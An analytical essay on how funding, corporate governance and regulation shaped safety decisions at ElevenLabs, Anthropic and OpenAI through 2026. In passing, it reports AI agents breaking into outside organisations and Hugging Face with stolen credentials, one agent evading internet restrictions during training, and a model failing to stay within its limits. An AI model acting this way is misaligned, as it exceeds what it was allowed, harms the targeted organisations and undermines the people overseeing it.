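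Four of the eight safeguards came within three months of a funding round, but this is weak evidence of a connection because the rounds were frequent. ElevenLabs announced five between January 2023 and February 2026, so nearly a third of the months since January 2023 fall within three months of one. If the safeguards had come at random times, there would be about a one in four chance that at least four of them fell in those months.

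The content of the safeguards is better evidence of what prompted them than their timing. The payment rule dealt with the anonymous accounts behind the 4chan clips, and the first blocked list covered the kind of person Kramer had imitated. A general wish to spend new money on safety would not explain why the safeguards matched the abuses so closely. ElevenLabs named safety among the uses of its Series C in January 2025, when there was no public scandal of the same size. The next safeguard in the table came eight months later and addressed actors.

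The company may still have planned some of these measures before the incidents that seem to explain them. The 2024 elections were foreseeable, and a team may already have been working on blocked voices when the robocall forced it to finish. Fletcher's remark about new laws and Staniszewski's about what businesses require are the closest evidence to direct testimony, but both speakers had reasons to sound responsive. The no-go list appeared quickly, which suggests that the company built it with the people and money it already had, since it would have had little time to hire anyone with the Series B.

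Growth could also explain why scandals and funding rounds overlap. ElevenLabs's product launch in January 2023 attracted both customers who impressed investors and users who harassed celebrities, and the company had to deal with both groups within weeks. A company whose user base is growing fast will keep raising money and discovering new kinds of misuse, so rounds and safeguards would often coincide even if no investor paid for a safeguard.

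## Who decides at the large labs

In an ordinary company, the board can order managers to spend more on safety, and shareholders who dislike the result can replace the board. ElevenLabs seems to work this way. Its founders run it, and two of its investors have seats on the board. Little else about its charter is public, and there is no sign that a trust or foundation has power over its directors. If its managers decided to cut moderation, those investors would be best placed to object.

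Anthropic and OpenAI have more elaborate arrangements, which they say let them put safety ahead of profit. Decisions that cost the companies money are a better test of these arrangements than the charters, and there were several in 2026.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance profit against the responsible development of advanced AI, but this duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue over a failure to strike this balance, so someone harmed by a cyberattack carried out with Claude cannot sue on these grounds. In a listed company, the stockholders who sue must own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Courts also accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something no sensible person would approve. The duty therefore allows directors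 to spend stockholders' money on safety but seldom forces them to.

The votes matter more. In its October filing, Anthropic divided them among five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
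| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |

Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can decide a stockholder vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, and public investors cannot outvote them.

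The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. There should be five of them, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust cannot set a budget or stop a training run, but it chooses most of the directors on the board, which can do both. The trust is therefore the only body outside management with a formal way to force Anthropic to spend more on safety.

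The trust's appointees have made up a majority of the board only since April 2026, when it chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, asked on a discussion forum whether the trust really elects a majority and answered "Kinda". On thezvi's reading of the filing, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees' Class E shares vote with them, and employees get those votes almost entirely by pledging shares to charity. The Class F share will expire once enough founders have left, and the trust would then have the final say. thezvi expects the trust to behave like a competent governance body rather than a safety body.

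This structure protects managers who want to spend on safety from stockholders who don't. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported in September that Anthropic had warned buyers, in a draft of its filing, that its decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". The structure does much less to restrain founders who want to move fast, and they have a lot of money at stake. According to Financial Express, each held more than 240 million shares at the end of September, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion.

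In July, before these details were public, itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considered whether Anthropic's scaling policy, its customers, the partners financing its computing capacity, public shareholders or the trust could make the company postpone its next training run. The newsletter dismissed all but the trust, and said the trust's strength would depend on the prospectus. The prospectus has since confirmed the trust's majority on the board and the means of overruling it.

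Suppliers have no votes but may have more influence than their shares suggest. Broadcom provides Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to lend it money to pay for that equipment and bought about $1 billion of its stock on 20 November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Because Anthropic has already committed to pay for most of its chips, a board that wanted a long pause would have to find another use for them or leave them idle.

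### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, its business has belonged to OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit, which is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time. It received about 26% of the shares in the reorganisation, slightly less than Microsoft.

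The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, set conditions before they let the reorganisation go ahead. Under the conditions that Delaware's attorney general listed in a statement of October 2025, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also require extra precautions, up to halting the release of a model.

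On paper, this is stronger than anything at Anthropic, where directors must always weigh profit and the trust can act only by changing directors. But nearly the same people sit on the boards of the foundation and the company, so they are mostly supervising themselves.

The nonprofit's formal control over OpenAI has also failed once. In November 2023 its board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. At the time, employees were about to sell shares in a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. This gave them a financial interest in Altman's return, though they had other reasons to back him. The planned sale may therefore have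 weakened the board, which was responsible for the company's safety.

### Anthropic's delays before the listing

Anthropic's managers have given up sales for safety since the company was very small. In the summer of 2022, when the company had about 50 employees, Amodei decided to keep testing the first version of Claude instead of releasing it, because a release might start a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race started anyway. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* estimates that Amodei's decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars.

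In a smaller case, in February 2025, staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for release, might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were about to launch their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests. After nearly a week, the team concluded that the model was less dangerous than it had feared, and the company released it. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg report, quotes Amodei as calling the delay painful. The case suggests that a pending round does not always make managers rush, though a delay of a few days was unlikely to frighten investors.

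A year later, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge that could have required much longer delays. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, the company now promises to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. It also promises to delay development if its leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

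The leaders make both judgments themselves. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, because it only has to make a safety argument that it finds convincing itself. Lack of money cannot explain the change, since Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month. Kaplan attributes it to the collective action problem from the race models.

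Anthropic did stop some work that summer, after Claude broke into three organisations during security tests. On 30 July it disclosed the break-ins, which staff had discovered by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company halted outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks. Most of that training had resumed by the start of September.

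### The six-week delay

Amodei announced a longer delay on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The company moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

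Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It had already moved dozens, mostly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (running finished models). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists their new work as alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are about 2% of its staff. Glass.ai counted 119 safety staff there in March, using a definition that Anthropic disputed. Even if the true number was several times higher, the move is a large increase.

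According to thezvi's summary of the October filing, Anthropic would slow down only with the rest of the industry. The announcement is hard to reconcile with that summary, because Anthropic slowed down alone five weeks after filing. Its chief executive describes the measures as "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a company that declines to promise something in a prospectus can still do it later. The delay also covers only one training run, while research on other models continues. Amodei still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable" and wants a law that would slow every lab. The announcement therefore shows that Anthropic will accept a short delay even if its rivals don't delay, but not that it would accept a long one. Thezvi's summary did not lead readers to expect even a short delay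 without rivals.

The cost of the delay is uncertain. Six weeks of revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate is about $7.7 billion, but the company can keep selling its existing models. If the new model would have raised revenue by 20%, an invented figure, a six-week delay would forgo about $1.5 billion. Amodei argues that six weeks is substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But some of the staff now working on safety would have had less to do without a training run, so moving them costs the company less.

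Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The wait is meant to stop models from improving their successors faster than people can check them, which matters more as development speeds up. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

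The new money probably did not pay for any of this. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from the public offering and a simultaneous private share sale, Zinner reports, but it already had more than enough cash to move 100 people. The listing may have helped in another way, by bringing the founders' Class F share into effect. After that, no group of new stockholders could punish Amodei for the delay by voting against him.

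### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without supervision) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that outside researchers later found further incidents, which the researchers say OpenAI knew about and kept quiet.

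In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused further training and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced that decision to an agent that had evaded internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites.

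At the end of September, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its limits in internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers. Altman, citing safety, also postponed the company's stock-market listing to 2027; it had been tentatively planned for as early as the end of 2026. Postponing a sale of shares is an unusual way to show concern for safety, because the money might have paid for safety work. It does spare managers from presenting a fast-growing business to new investors while they are holding products back.

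| Decision | Date | Length | Did an incident come first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back the first Claude | Summer 2022 | Several months | No |
| Anthropic tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet further | February 2025 | Nearly a week | No, but staff raised a warning |
| Anthropic pauses riskier reinforcement learning | Summer 2026 | Several weeks | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning before release | August 2026 | Two weeks | Yes |
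| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | No end date given | Yes, and failed internal tests |
| Anthropic delays its next training run | November 2026 | At least six weeks | No, according to Amodei |

Managers announced all six decisions. It is unclear whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee demanded any of the pauses, or whether Anthropic's trust played a part in the November delay. The charters may have made these decisions easier, but neither body is publicly known to have forced reluctant managers to spend money or give up sales.

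### Employees

Employees have no formal power over safety budgets, but a lab cannot easily replace its best researchers. Amodei says he uses this leverage deliberately. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become more interested in the practice. This is one way safety spending could pay for itself. thezvi warns that candidates may name a safety practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

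In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking governments to "pace" the development of the most capable AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found evidence for the letter's claim that AI is moving rapidly towards automating AI research. They were less sure how far automation would speed up progress or create severe risks. If a slowdown became necessary, they would want governments to set danger thresholds, then give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer. Of the policies discussed in 2026, this comes closest to regulating how much a lab spends on safety.

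In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both labs, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* quotes Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, as saying he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Such statements help explain why the chief executives called for a slowdown that week. By late November, many employees at both labs no longer thought their strongest internal models could be released safely, according to an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources and relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

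Employees who speak up can also lose their jobs. In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had dismissed them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI replied that they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to an Associated Press story carried by KSL. The two accounts disagree mainly about whether the rules were clear, which outsiders cannot settle without knowing what the researchers shared and with whom. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be slower to raise concerns like those that had helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before.

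### The White House accord and the laws

The US government has responded mainly with voluntary commitments. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a 308-word accord at the White House. They agreed that advanced labs should follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their progress. The administration has not explained how it will check compliance. Sarah Myers West, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, told the Associated Press that the commitments companies made under President Biden had at least included specific guidelines for tests and reports.

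David Robinson, who had recently resigned from a senior role on OpenAI's safety team, called the accord "no substitute for hard law". Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, doubts that evaluators inside a company can resist pressure from it. Early experience with Anthropic's evaluators gives his doubt some support. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary published on thezvi, praises the labs for admitting evaluators but finds that the labs have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

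State laws are binding but require disclosure more than spending. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law sets a minimum budget, headcount or share of compute for safety. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter. President Trump signed an order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state regulation of AI, so these laws may not last.

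Disclosure can still change behaviour, since companies do not always volunteer bad news. KTVU reports that Google revealed in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. But Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* argues that starting with disclosure would be too slow if very powerful AI were only a year or two away, as Amodei then believed. Amodei later moved closer to this view, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were not enough.

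His November proposals go much further. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, and regulators could block training they judged too dangerous. The proposals don't specify an amount of money, but a lab that wanted to train a model would have to spend whatever it took to satisfy the regulator. This would work like the economists' rule that sets safety spending directly, and it would apply to rival labs too.

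### Whether regulation would protect the leading labs

Critics say that the companies asking for regulation would benefit from it. Much of the cost of audits and risk assessments is fixed, so it burdens small companies most. If compliance cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% for a challenger with $100 million in revenue. A limit on the pace of progress could also keep Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead.

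The Chinese newspaper Global Times made a similar charge, accusing Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Others saw his September essay as marketing before the share sale. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests a different commercial motive, since spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch.

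Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, mentions the accusation of regulatory capture but says that Anthropic has argued for regulation despite it. The details of his November proposals are a better answer to the accusation. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and companies to stay liable for harm even when they have complied with regulations. A company seeking protection would be more likely to ask for one weak national law and immunity from lawsuits.

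Lawmakers can also exempt small companies. California's full set of duties applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom a $20 million cost would be less than 4% of revenue. Fist and colleagues make their recommendations on the condition that new rules do not concentrate power in a few companies. An exemption helps a challenger less once its models approach those of the leaders, which is when a licensing system would require it to get a regulator's permission to train. The leading labs would know most about the models being tested and could influence the tests. The critics' case is therefore stronger against a licensing system than against disclosure laws.

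### What investors have said about safety

Before the listing, investors and analysts treated Anthropic's governance as a risk to the share price. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might discount the stock because of the company's public-benefit status. PitchBook (2026) scored the company's governance at 8.0, with a possible range of 5.5 to 8.5 once the prospectus appeared. This was the widest range on its scorecard, and most of it was below the current score. One unknown was whether the founders would keep control, which they did.

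In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, worried that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability might outpace safety.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the costly six-week safety delay. The company had sold its shares at $83 and briefly reached a valuation of $2 trillion on the first day of trading, but by the second day the price had fallen back close to $83. One day's trading cannot show that investors liked the delay, because other news may have moved the price, but the rise makes it unlikely that they considered the delay a serious loss.

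Stockholders may also have had a financial reason to welcome caution. Anthropic warned in its filing that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Stockholders would then bear much of the loss, up to the full value of their shares.
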